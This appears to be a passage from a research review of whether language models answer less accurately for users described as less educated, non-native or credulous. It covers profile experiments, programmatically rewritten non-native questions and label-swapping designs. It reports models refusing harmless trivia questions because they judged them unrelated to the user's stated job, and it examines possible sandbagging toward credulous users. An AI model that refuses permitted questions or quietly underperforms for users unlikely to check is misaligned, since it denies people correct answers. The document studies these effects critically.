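Length can't explain these results, because the on-topic profiles were also about a sentence long and significantly raised PubMedQA accuracy in three of the models. The effect seems to depend on whether the user's background fits the question.

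The replies support this explanation. Akpinar and colleagues classified 2,000 cases in which a model answered correctly with the unrelated profile or with no profile, but not both. In 868, the model claimed not to know something. In 565 it said the question did not match the user's background, and in 206 it refused to answer for that reason (a reply could fall into several categories). One model told a professional swimmer from Colombia that a question about the inventor of the hovercraft did not seem related to swimming. In another reply, the model refused to tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli, and objected to helping with illegal activities. The model adopted the user's identity in only 35 cases, so that confusion seems to have been a minor cause.

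These replies count as tailoring, since the model understood the question and answered differently because of who was asking. But it was responding to a job that didn't fit the question, which is very different from being uneducated or a learner of English. The four main biographies from Poole-Dayan and colleagues mix job fit with education and English proficiency, because SciQ's science questions suit the two educated scientists better than Alexei and Jimmy. The matched pairs with identical hobbies are less open to this objection.

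Akpinar and colleagues measured the losses in the table while using a system prompt meant to prevent them. It told each model to act as an objective question-answering assistant and give accurate, clear and concise responses. An unrelated profile changed Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 89% of its baseline value without the prompt and by 58% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompt reduced the change from 22% to 0.3%. A plain instruction can therefore remove most of the effect in some cases, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost 9 points on PubMedQA.

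### Reading level, authority and credulity

In three Claude models, Akpinar and colleagues also varied what the profile implied about the user's abilities. Each profile was again about the subject of the question, so comparing one with another keeps the topic and approximate length the same. Reading level is the closest of these traits to English proficiency. These are some of the accuracy scores:

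| Model and question set | No profile | Advanced reader | Developing reader | Basic reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, PubMedQA | 40.2 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SimpleQA | 12.2 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA | 54.7 | 53.8 | 54.0 | 48.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PubMedQA | 53.2 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, PubMedQA | 45.0 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 44.5 |

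The three models and five question sets give 30 comparisons between the basic reader and one of the better readers. Ten of these, all in the two Sonnet models, show a significant difference, and in all ten the basic reader got less accurate answers. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, and they would probably not all be in the same direction.

This is some of the best evidence that a description of the user's abilities can lower accuracy, but it isn't evidence about non-native speakers. The basic reader in the printed example is "a young student", so the models may have been reacting to age. Akpinar and colleagues note that the Sonnet models often redirected less capable users to simpler content, which is a natural response to a child who asks a graduate-level physics question.

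Profiles with different levels of authority, such as a high school student and a professional historian, produced no consistent pattern. Claude 3 Sonnet was more accurate for experts than for the least expert users on GPQA (37.8% compared with 33.0%), but less accurate for experts on PubMedQA (44.6% compared with 49.2%). If models generally gave worse answers to people who know less, experts should have received better answers on PubMedQA too.

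The credulity profiles come closer to testing sandbagging, since a credulous user is less likely to check an answer than a sceptical one. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on TriviaQA was 49.4% for credulous users and 78.3% for sceptical ones. This gap is weaker evidence of sandbagging than its size suggests, because the model often lectured credulous users about critical thinking instead of answering the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by about half for both types of user, to 14.5% and 16.0%, with no significant difference between them. If the model were exploiting users who don't check, its accuracy should not have fallen so far for users who demand primary sources.

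### A placebo biography

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when it isn't about the user. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document or a random chat history to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on GPQA fell from 84.4% to 72.0% with either one. A version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81.6% to about 77%. All seven models tested did worse on average across 11 sets of tasks.

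*EXCISE* (2026) added a single irrelevant sentence to medical exam questions, such as a medical detail about someone other than the patient, and the accuracy of nine open models fell by 19 to 32 points. The researchers chose each sentence to favour a particular wrong option, so an ordinary biography should lower accuracy much less, though it could happen to contain a word that favours a wrong option.

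*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) identifies one way this happens. Models give a higher probability to words already in the prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B completes "Greece is located in", a preceding "Bananas are yellow" makes "yellow" a more likely answer. Related text can also help. After a sentence about the language of Russia, the model was more likely to name Spanish as the language of Argentina. This could partly explain why on-topic profiles sometimes raised accuracy in the experiments by Akpinar and colleagues.

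Longer user histories can also reduce accuracy. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), performance on factual questions fell substantially as the stored history grew. Training can make a model less distractible. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, irrelevant documents lowered factual scores by 30–40%, and training on examples with irrelevant text cut the loss to 10%. A loss found in a 2024 model may therefore be absent from its successors even if their developers did nothing to address bias.

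A placebo biography is a stricter version of the neutral-text control. It also describes a user, in the same length and style as the real biography, but has no bearing on the user's English. One word can be enough to separate the two:

- "I live in Leeds and work in a bakery. I am still learning English."
- "I live in Leeds and work in a bakery. I am still learning chess."

Suppose a model scores 90% with no biography, 84% with a chess player's biography and 83% with an English learner's. Comparing the learner's score with the no-biography score suggests a penalty of 7 points, but 6 of those come from having a biography at all. The chess player's biography is a placebo that also controls for the model deciding that a question is irrelevant to the person described, which neutral text would not do.

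One placebo isn't enough, because trivial details can have effects of their own. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight models a name or a favourite colour. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case, and these details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The figures exaggerate the typical effect because they use the worst result from twelve names or six colours, and the details described the model, not the user. Still, the results show why it would help to run, say, 19 placebo biographies alongside the one about learning English. If learning English made no difference, that biography would have only a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest.

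Changing one word may also alter more than one of the traits a model infers about the user. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the example of a simulated shopper whose choice of phone-case colour can shift when only the shopper's attitude to risk is changed in the prompt. A model might similarly infer that someone learning English has had little schooling. Stating the same level of schooling in both biographies would reduce that problem.

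*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses controls like these in an experiment on characters that models play. It compares a character's own biography with neutral facts of the same length and with facts from other characters' biographies. Only the character's own biography produced the positive effect the researchers were looking for.

None of the main studies of education or English proficiency had a full placebo. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested a baseline with no biography, but did not test a neutral biography. In the replication by Vaugrante and colleagues, the educated user's profile is a partial placebo for the uneducated user's. Akpinar and colleagues' random profiles come closest to a full placebo, but they change the user's job, interests and country all at once. The nativeness labels that Reusens and colleagues added to real users' prompts contain much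 less text that could distract a model.

### Where a profile effect has been shown

The strongest evidence comes from factual questions put to Claude models released in 2024. Claude 3 Opus was much less accurate on science exam questions for a less educated Iranian than for an educated one with the same hobbies. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less accurate for basic readers than for better readers on several question sets. The profiles compared in each case covered similar subjects, so distraction is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

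The evidence for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 comes only from profiles unrelated to the question. DeepSeek-R1's only significant loss was on PubMedQA, and Llama 4 Maverick also lost 2.4 points on SimpleQA. GPT-4 was slightly less accurate for less educated users, but the biographies in those experiments differed in more than education. On reasoning tasks, education has made no measurable difference to accuracy averaged across models, although a loss of a few points in one model could easily have gone unnoticed.

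English proficiency itself has not yet been proven to affect accuracy. The biographies of non-native speakers that lowered accuracy were written in broken English and tested without a placebo, and the studies that best controlled for extra text varied traits other than proficiency.

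## How much accuracy is lost when only the wording becomes non-native?

Rewording questions in non-native English can cause large losses in accuracy, even when the prompt includes no information about the user. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote MMLU questions in beginner-level English. ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the first language imitated. By comparison, GPT-4 lost less than 3 points on science questions when a biography described a user with little schooling.

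Some of that fall may be information loss, because a program did the rewriting and could have spoiled some of the questions.

### How a program writes non-native English

Rewriting 14,000 exam questions by hand would take far too long, so researchers have language models do it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, describe the program that Liu and colleagues used. It imitates a chosen first language and CEFR level in four steps:

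1. It simplifies the vocabulary. For level A, a model swaps harder words for easier ones until at most 15% of the words are above that level. If it can't simplify a question that far, it drops the question.
2. It removes grammar that a learner at that level would not yet use, going by a catalogue of 1,222 constructions.
3. It adds errors typical of the first language. Lee and colleagues found these by running a grammar checker over learners' essays and testing which types of error went with which language, which gave about ten types for each.
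4. After every change to the grammar, a second model compares the new sentence with the old one and rejects the change if the meaning is different.

One maths problem begins "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert". After one change to plural nouns and another to prepositions, it begins "Joe has twice many car Robert".

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a separate program, MulTypo, that adds typing errors. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or deletes a letter, or swaps two letters. The typo rate is the number of errors per word, so a 20-word question gets 14 errors at a rate of 0.7. MulTypo leaves numbers alone, whether in digits or words, because a different number would change the answer.

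Native speakers make typos too, so typos are weak evidence of a writer's first language. They are still a useful comparison because they make a question hard to read without changing its intended words or their order.

### What four models lost

Liu and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, with eight first languages and three typo rates. They used only level A, partly to make the losses as visible as possible, so their results describe beginners and not the average non-native user. These are the MMLU scores in percent, with the rewritten questions averaged over the eight languages and typos at the 0.7 rate:

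| Model | Standard English | Rewritten | Severe typos | Rewritten, with severe typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 42.2 |

ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 15 points with rewriting and about 5 with severe typos. Difficulty reading the text is probably not the only problem, since most people would think a sentence with typos in more than half its words looks far worse than "Joe has twice many car Robert". The rewriting also deletes some words and replaces others, whereas the typos keep them all.

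The pattern is similar on two other tests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems told as short stories, rewriting lowered scores by 19 to 22 points. Severe typos lowered the strongest models' scores by 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' scores by up to 19. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, rewriting lowered scores by 10 to 12 points and severe typos by about 3.

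On the other three benchmarks, which grade longer replies, the order of the losses is less consistent. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4o, ChatGPT-5.2 lost twice as much from rewriting as from severe typos, but the other three models lost more from the typos. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, all four models lost more from typos.

The baseline is also somewhat uncertain. When Lee and colleagues rewrote MMLU at level A, only 7,246 of its 14,042 questions remained after the vocabulary step. Liu and colleagues do not state whether their score for standard English covers all the questions or only the remaining ones. If it covers all of them, it and the level A score come from different sets of questions. The program tends to drop long and difficult questions, such as those on professional law, so this mismatch could well hide some of the loss.

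### Do grammar errors and typos add up?

Real learners make both kinds of error at once. To see how the losses combine, Liu and colleagues calculate an interaction term:

δ = (loss from rewriting + loss from typos) − loss from both together.

The combined loss equals the sum of the two separate losses if δ is zero, is smaller than the sum if δ is positive, and is larger if δ is negative.

For Llama 3 8B on MMLU with severe typos, rewriting alone lowered accuracy by 0.206, typos alone by 0.191, and both together by 0.269. The combined loss was about 13 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses (δ = 0.206 + 0.191 − 0.269 = 0.128). Liu and colleagues explain this as saturation, meaning that typos can't further lower accuracy on questions the model already fails because of grammar errors.

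That is plausible, but Llama's score on standard English is worth checking. δ is calculated directly from it, so if the score is 5 points too high, δ is also 5 points too high. The score is 69.2%, identical to Qwen's. It drops by 10.5 points at the lightest typo rate, while the other models lose between 0.6 and 2 points. When the questions are in non-native English, the same typo rate lowers Llama's score by only about 1 point. Saturation could produce this pattern, but so could an error in the score for standard English.

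Liu and colleagues report a δ of about 0.108 for ChatGPT-5.2, which doesn't match their scores. With Arabic as the first language and severe typos, the separate losses are 16.9 and 4.9 points, which sum to 21.8, and the combined loss is 21.6. That makes δ 0.2 points, or 0.002. The average over the eight languages is about half a point, so the combined loss for ChatGPT-5.2 is nearly the sum of the separate losses. The same is true on GSM8K, where δ averages 0.001 over all models and conditions.

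None of this explains why rewriting lowers accuracy. The interaction term, δ, describes how two kinds of error combine. Whatever its value, a model could be misreading both kinds or reacting to the writer in both cases.

### Could anyone still answer the rewritten questions?

Liu and colleagues relied on Trans-EnV to preserve the meaning and did not check that it did, so both studies depend on the checks by Lee and colleagues.

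In the first check, three people with academic-level English judged 25 rewritten sentences from each of six candidate models for the rewriting. They found that 23 of the 25 sentences from Gemma 2 27B, the model later used, preserved the meaning. With so few sentences, the true share could be anywhere between about 74% and 99%.

In the second check, which is more informative and less reassuring, Lee and colleagues had people judge 200 sentences that the meaning checker had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. Of the accepted sentences, 83.6% had kept their meaning, so about one in six had not. The program makes an average of three changes per question when it imitates Arabic speakers on GSM8K. If every change carried that risk independently, only 58% of those questions would keep their meaning (0.836³). The risks are probably not independent, and a change in meaning doesn't always change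 the answer. Still, errors at this rate could account for the whole loss on GSM8K.

The checker's instructions also tell it to ignore missing or incorrect prepositions. That does no harm in "I am interested on music", but a maths problem can depend on whether a shop raised its price *by* 20 dollars or *to* 20 dollars. Missing subjects are another risk. Consider an invented problem:

- "Tom has 12 marbles and gives 5 to Ana. She loses 2. How many does Tom have?"
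- "Tom has 12 marbles and gives 5 to Ana. Loses 2. How many does Tom have?"

The answer to the first version is 7. Most readers of the second would assume that Tom lost the marbles and answer 5. The second version keeps all the numbers and main words, so it could easily pass the checker, and a model that interpreted it correctly would get the question wrong.

The scores themselves suggest that this happened often. These are some of the GSM8K results that Lee and colleagues report for level A:

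| | Standard English | Arabic | Spanish | Japanese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.9 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 80.0 | 86.6 |
| o4-mini | 96.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 87.7 |
| Changes per question | none | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

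The models other than GPT-4o mini come from four developers and differ considerably in ability, yet their scores fall to almost the same level within each language. Misreading should have hurt the more capable models less, and tailoring should have varied between models trained differently. A shared ceiling of about 70% for Arabic would be expected if roughly a quarter of the questions no longer had the original answer.

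The published lists of errors include leaving out the subject for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, but not for French, German, Italian or Japanese. In all seven models that Lee and colleagues tested on GSM8K, scores were higher for each of the four languages without this error than for any of the six with it. The number of changes can't explain this by itself, since the program makes as many changes for Japanese as for Arabic. Missing subjects are a good candidate for the cause, but with only ten languages, some other difference between the lists could be responsible.

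Lee and colleagues explain the ranking differently. They point out that French and Italian are better represented than Arabic and Turkish in the text used to train models, and that languages further from English tend to bring larger losses. Both could matter, but the program makes only about one change per question for French and Italian, compared with about three for Arabic and Turkish, so the ranking may have more to do with the program than with the models. For example, Italian speakers often leave out subjects in their own language too, but the program has no rule for it.

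Trans-EnV can also imitate English dialects. It makes 4.3 changes per GSM8K question for the Newfoundland dialect, more than for Arabic speakers, but Qwen2.5 72B lost only 6 points on the Newfoundland version, compared with 26 for Arabic speakers. Dialect rewriting skips the vocabulary step, but that step can't explain most of the difference, because it also applies to Italian speakers, for whom Qwen lost only 9 points.

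The largest losses in the study, around 46 points, are on WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two options completes a sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6% at level A, below the 50% expected from guessing. The instructions allowed models to reply "none of the above" when neither option fitted, but that reply always counts as wrong. A model that gave this reply to broken questions would therefore score below 50%, so such a score is very weak evidence of how well a model understands learners.

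The MMLU results from Liu and colleagues fit the same explanation reasonably well. If a share u of the questions became unanswerable and the model guessed among four options, its accuracy P would fall by u × (P − 0.25), so stronger models would lose more points. To match the actual losses, u would have to be 25% for ChatGPT-5.2, 28% for DeepSeek and 29% for Qwen, which is nearly the same for three models of very different strength. For Llama, u would have to be 47%, so either it misread many more questions or its standard score is wrong.

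Information loss can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, however. On IFEval, rewriting took DeepSeek-V3.2 from 74.7% to 74.1%, but ChatGPT-5.2 from 78.4% to 64.3%. If the rewriting had removed the instructions, DeepSeek could not have followed them either. The models differed less on ARC, a set of science exam questions, where level A rewriting lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 10 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 14. Gemini's smaller drop may be partly due to better guessing, but it probably also understood the rewritten questions better.

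### Three ways to check

The most direct check is to give the rewritten questions to people. If fluent readers who can solve the originals fail the rewritten versions, the rewriting has removed information needed to answer them, but if they succeed where the model fails, the fault lies with the model. GSM8K would suit this test well because most adults can do the arithmetic, whereas many MMLU questions need specialist knowledge. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, had annotators answer logic problems in both their original form and a version reworded with synonyms and different sentence structures. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a test for non-native English.

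Blind reconstruction is another way to check whether a rewritten question keeps its meaning. Someone who has never seen the original reads the rewritten question and writes down what they think it means, and a second person compares that with the original. This is stricter than asking whether two sentences mean the same. A judge who has just read "twice as many cars as Robert" will easily understand "twice many car Robert", but a reader who sees only the second version might hesitate. The checks on Trans-EnV all compared the two versions side by side, and none of the studies in this section used blind reconstruction.

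The option that takes the least work is to mark the questions that have lost a necessary term and score the rest separately. *Out of Style* (2025) has a simple rule for this. Two researchers checked 250 reworded search queries and accepted those that would get the same factual answer as the original. They rejected any that changed an entity, a relationship, or a limit of time or place. Among queries with typos and back-translated queries, they also rejected any with more than two altered characters in a name.

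Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in standard English and 75 after rewriting. The markers find that 12 of the rewritten questions have lost something essential. The model answered 11 of those 12 correctly before rewriting and 1 after. On the other 88, it goes from 79 correct to 74, so excluding the 12 shrinks the gap from 15 percentage points to about 6.

Checks like these don't always eliminate the loss. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed test questions in small ways, such as adding typos or deleting common little words. A change counted as harmless only if it kept the correct answer the same and removed nothing necessary. A model judged 100 examples of each type of change on each test, and three experts also judged 35 for the riskiest types. The crucial information was intact in 99.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 still lost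 roughly 2% on MMLU from typos alone. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level change lowered its score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning by 9.3.

These were not imitations of non-native writers, and the averages use only the worst change on each test. But they suggest that current models lose a few points when a question is badly written but still answerable. A loss of 15 points on MMLU, or 25 on GSM8K, is much larger.

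### Requests for writing instead of exam answers

A missing preposition matters less in a request for an email than in a maths problem. Zhou and colleagues built their dataset, FABLE, from real requests that people had typed into chatbots in Chinese, including for summaries, emails and fiction. A model translated these into English at various levels of the five dimensions of fluency, from content to mechanics. One request, translated at the lowest level on all five, begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". It still includes every requirement in the original, including the length of the email.

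The full dataset has 190,911 prompts, including English ones. All 34 models answered the same sample of 5,000, and another model graded the replies from 1 to 5. Each extra point of fluency in one dimension came with a grade 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, so moving from the lowest to the highest level of a single dimension would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Models ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The analysis leaves out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions to estimate its effect.

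The grade covers overall quality, including creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, so the 0.14-point difference doesn't measure accuracy alone and can't be converted into a number of wrong answers. The grader is also imperfect, with a correlation of 0.55 between its grades and those of human raters.

Content had one of the strongest effects, but a prompt with poor content may leave out part of the original request. The grader compares the reply with a full translation of that request, which the answering model never saw. If the weaker prompt omits the word limit, a model can follow the prompt exactly and still lose marks. However, when people rated 100 translations for how well they kept the original intent, the average was 4.13 out of 5, and prompts at lower content levels scored no worse than the others. Serious loss of information is probably uncommon in FABLE, though this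 average doesn't rule it out.

Grammar seems to have affected quality less than content or mechanics did. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was even associated with slightly worse replies. This is hard to explain if models generally have trouble understanding learners' grammar, but easier to explain if they usually interpret it correctly unless a missing word changes the question.

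Evidence from only three models suggests that replies mirror a prompt's organisation and vocabulary, while evidence from all 34 suggests that they don't copy its spelling mistakes. A learner who asks for help with a formal letter may therefore get one with perfect spelling but a plain vocabulary and a loose structure, which could result from either imitation or tailoring.

### The wording still identifies the writer

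If people could answer every rewritten question and the models could not, that would rule out information loss. It would not show that the models misunderstood the questions, because a model can also infer something about the writer from broken English and might adjust its answer accordingly.

Even polished writing can contain strong clues to the writer's native language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3 14B trained to sort paper abstracts into eight groups by the researcher's native language. Among abstracts written before language models became widespread, it recognised 88% of those by native Chinese speakers and 72% of those by native French speakers, compared with about 12% expected from guessing. The result shows that the clues exist, but not that an ordinary chatbot, which lacks this training, acts on them.

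An exam question is much shorter than an abstract, but a level A version contains far more errors, and Trans-EnV selects many of them because they are typical of a particular first language. Better imitation of a Spanish speaker therefore makes it easier to tell that the writer speaks Spanish. Prompts from real non-native speakers would avoid the program's mistakes but would still contain the same clues.

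Comparing the accuracy lost to typos and to non-native grammar doesn't isolate a model's reaction to the writer. Typos reveal less about the writer, but the two changes also differ in how much information they destroy and how hard they make the text to understand. If ChatGPT-5.2 lost 5 points from typos and 15 from non-native grammar, any of these differences could contribute to the extra 10-point loss.

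Tailoring is perhaps less likely in maths, where a model can't make a numerical answer easier for a beginner. It could still reach a wrong answer by doing less work on the problem or skipping steps in its reasoning. On a question about history or medicine, it could choose the popular answer over the correct one.

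## What happens when wording and stated identity are varied separately?

Rewording a question changes both how hard it is to understand and what it reveals about the writer. The biographies in the main profile studies also changed more than one thing, because they included hobbies, jobs and broken English.

A crossed design needs only a short label to state the writer's identity. The model receives every prompt twice, once labeled as a native speaker's and once as a non-native speaker's. Half of the labels are false, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the wording.

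### The arithmetic of a crossed design

The design produces four accuracy scores. Let N stand for native and X for non-native, with the wording first and the label second, so that NX is the accuracy on native wording with a non-native label. Then:

wording effect = ½[(NN − XN) + (NX − XX)]

label effect = ½[(NN − NX) + (XN − XX)]

interaction = (XN − XX) − (NN − NX)

The wording effect is the average drop in accuracy from non-native wording when the label stays the same. The label effect is the average drop from a non-native label when the wording stays the same. The interaction is zero if the non-native label lowers accuracy equally for both kinds of wording, and positive if it lowers accuracy more for non-native wording.

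Model M, the hypothetical model that misreads ten questions in every hundred, has a wording effect of 10 points and a label effect of zero. Model T, which tailors its answers to the stated profile, has a wording effect of zero and a label effect of 10 points.

The averages can mislead when the interaction is large. Suppose a model reads every question correctly but simplifies its answers whenever either the grammar or the label suggests a non-native writer. It would score 90 for NN and 80 for the other three. Both effects would be 5 points, wrongly suggesting that the model misread some questions and tailored its answers to others. The interaction of −10 indicates that the two averages don't describe the model well.

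Even if wording and stated identity do not interact, the wording effect may include some tailoring, because a model can ignore the stated identity and infer the writer's background from their grammar. The design therefore isolates only the response to a stated identity.

### Real writers with true and false labels

Reusens and colleagues ran the main published experiment of this kind. They took 100 examples from each of ten existing task sets and removed part of each prompt. Participants saw the task and the answer the model should give, then wrote the missing part to elicit that answer. After removing unusable attempts, the researchers had 12,519 prompts from 124 people, with 4,264 written by 38 native speakers and 8,255 by 86 non-native speakers.

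Five of the ten tasks, such as choosing which of two sentences fits a gap in a story, have an objectively correct answer. One asks for a star rating of a food review, and the other four ask for a piece of writing.

The label was one sentence in the system prompt: "Respond as if you are interacting with a non-native English speaker", or the same sentence with "native" in place of "non-native". The two versions differ only in that word, so each serves as a control for the other.

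The preprint gives these accuracy scores for the objective tasks, in percent. The effects in the last three columns follow from the formulas above and are in percentage points:

| Model | Native writer, native label | Native writer, non-native label | Non-native writer, native label | Non-native writer, non-native label | Label effect | Writer effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
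| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88 | 63 | 87 | 63 | 24.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 85 | 86 | 84 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 81 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 | 83 | 83 | 82 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 94 | 93 | 93 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a non-native label, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on native speakers' prompts and 24 on non-native speakers' prompts. Who had actually written the prompt made almost no difference. An experiment with only true labels would have found 88% accuracy for native speakers and 63% for non-native speakers, and could not have ruled out poor English as the cause of the whole gap.

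GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern, but much weaker, with no label effect and a one-point writer effect. The published scores are rounded to whole percentage points, so each effect in the table could be off by up to one point and each interaction by up to two. None of the interactions or half-point effects can be distinguished from zero.

The preprint also reports scores without any label, which show how much each label changed accuracy. Without a label, Sonnet scored 87% for both groups of writers, so the native label changed almost nothing and the non-native label lowered its accuracy. Haiku also lost about two points with the non-native label and none with the native one. GPT-3.5, by contrast, scored 82% and 81% for the two groups without a label, so the native label raised its accuracy by about two points and the non-native label barely changed it. Its label effect of 1.5 points therefore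 reflects a small benefit for people whom the prompt calls native, rather than a penalty for non-native speakers.

The version that Reusens and colleagues published in December 2025 replaces the preprint's table with charts. The axis of the chart for individual models starts at 65%, above both of Sonnet's low scores, so the preprint is the better source for the numbers. Both versions support the same main findings, that the label affected Sonnet most, whoever had written the prompt, and affected GPT-4o and Qwen least.

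The published paper describes a strong effect of the label and illustrates it with an average over the five models. Based on the preprint's figures, that average is 5.7 points, of which Sonnet, a model from early 2024, contributes 4.9. The average label effect for the other four models is one point. The pooled chart by itself could therefore easily mislead readers into thinking that models in general give worse answers to people described as non-native.

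### How much of Sonnet's loss consists of false answers?

The label tells the model to respond *as if* to a non-native speaker, which is practically a request for tailoring. A model that answers in simpler words or explains its choice is following the prompt, but it may lose marks for doing so if the task requires a single letter. A label that only stated a fact, such as "The user is a non-native speaker of English", would better test what a model does without being told to tailor its answer.

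With the non-native label, Sonnet often stopped using English, as if the instruction had asked it to. It replied in Spanish to 668 prompts, in French to 25, in Indonesian to 5, and in other languages to a handful more. The language it used was unrelated to the writer's first language.

Most of these replies came from one story task, Timetravel, in which the model has to answer "Option 1" or "Option 2". Reusens and colleagues added reminders about the form of the answer, such as "Only respond with the rating", to eight of the ten tasks, but not to Timetravel. They count an answer as correct only if it follows the instructions or a program can identify the choice automatically. A program that searches for "Option 2" could easily miss a correct answer written as "Opción 2".

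Unusable replies lower accuracy, which is the share of replies in a usable form multiplied by the share of usable replies that are correct. Sonnet averaged 87.5% with the native label. As a rough estimate, if its usable replies stayed that accurate with the non-native label, 28% of its replies would have to be unusable for accuracy to fall to 63% (63/87.5 = 0.72).

There were 703 replies in other languages. If the ten tasks had equal numbers of prompts, the five objective tasks had about 6,260 in total, and the foreign-language replies amount to 11% of that number. If the count covers only the prompts by non-native writers, they amount to 17% of those prompts. Replies in the wrong language would then account for roughly 40% to 60% of Sonnet's loss, provided that the count comes from a single run and that the program rejected all of them. Other format failures or wrong choices could account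 for the rest.

The food reviews suggest that format matters a good deal. In that task the model replies with a number from 1 to 5, which is the same whether it answers in English or Spanish. With the non-native label, Sonnet's accuracy went from 77% to 78% on native speakers' reviews and from 80% to 78% on non-native speakers' reviews. The label effect averaged half a point, compared with 24.5 points on the objective tasks. If the label had made Sonnet generally careless or unhelpful, its ratings should probably have become worse too. But rating a review is a different skill from choosing the right sentence for a story, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

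For the four writing tasks, the published version used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to grade the replies for fluency, coherence and relevance. The grades were similar with either label, but they don't measure whether the text is true, so they can't rule out an increase in false statements.

The smaller label effects also involve format. Haiku tended to explain why one option was better than the other, and GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the instructions. Haiku's explanations are less worrying, since a learner might well prefer them to just a letter.

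All of this counts as tailoring, and a user who gets an answer in a language he can't read gets worse service. But the accuracy score doesn't distinguish that reply from a confident false statement in plain English, and the published results don't show how often the label produced such false statements.

### What the writer effect includes

The writer effects in the table are between 0.5 and 1.5 points, far smaller than the 15 points that ChatGPT-5.2 lost on MMLU when a program rewrote the questions in beginner-level English. One likely reason is the writers' proficiency. Of the 86 non-native participants, 31 rated themselves at CEFR level C2, 41 at C1, 13 at B2, one at B1 and none at level A. In the published version, accuracy rose with the writer's level. The one-point gap for these mostly advanced speakers therefore can't be assumed to hold for beginners.

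The writers also composed parts of the questions themselves, so their prompts differ in content as well as grammar. Reusens and colleagues illustrate this with a task that asks the participant for three reasons why the sentence "We eat many people" makes no sense, with the best reason third. A native speaker wrote that eating people is physically impossible (A), that the number should be one and not many (B) and that it is cannibalism (C). A non-native speaker wrote that we aren't hungry (A), that people can't be eaten (B) and that eating people is a crime (C).

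GPT-4o chose C for the native speaker and B for the non-native speaker, and B was scored as an error. But the non-native speaker's English has no mistakes, and "People can't be eaten" is arguably a better explanation than "Eating people is a crime". Reusens and colleagues explain that B is a direct translation from the writer's first language, and that the writer meant something closer to the native speaker's option A. The model had no way of knowing that, so the error looks more like information loss than a failure to understand the prompt.

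Other errors are more likely to be failures of comprehension. When the researchers read through the mistakes, they found that less fluent phrasing in the Timetravel stories made the wrong option seem plausible. In two question-answering tasks, models misinterpreted questions because of how non-native speakers had phrased them. The researchers don't report how many errors were of each kind, or whether human readers given only the prompt would have made the same mistakes.

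The food reviews show how much the writers' content could differ. Without a label, GPT-4o was more accurate on non-native speakers' reviews than on native speakers' (84% compared with 77%). It tended to rate native speakers' reviews higher than the writers intended, which Reusens and colleagues attribute to cultural differences. Neither label had much effect on this. The seven-point writer effect in favour of non-native speakers is larger than any writer effect against them on the objective tasks.

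Accuracy also doesn't divide neatly between native and non-native speakers. In the published version, average accuracy on the objective tasks was highest, at 86.6%, for native speakers who had learned English from people from countries such as the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. It was 84.9% for other native speakers, slightly below the 85.2% for non-native speakers. Learners' mistakes can't explain the gap between the two groups of native speakers, but unfamiliar varieties of English, different habits of phrasing a task, or chance might.

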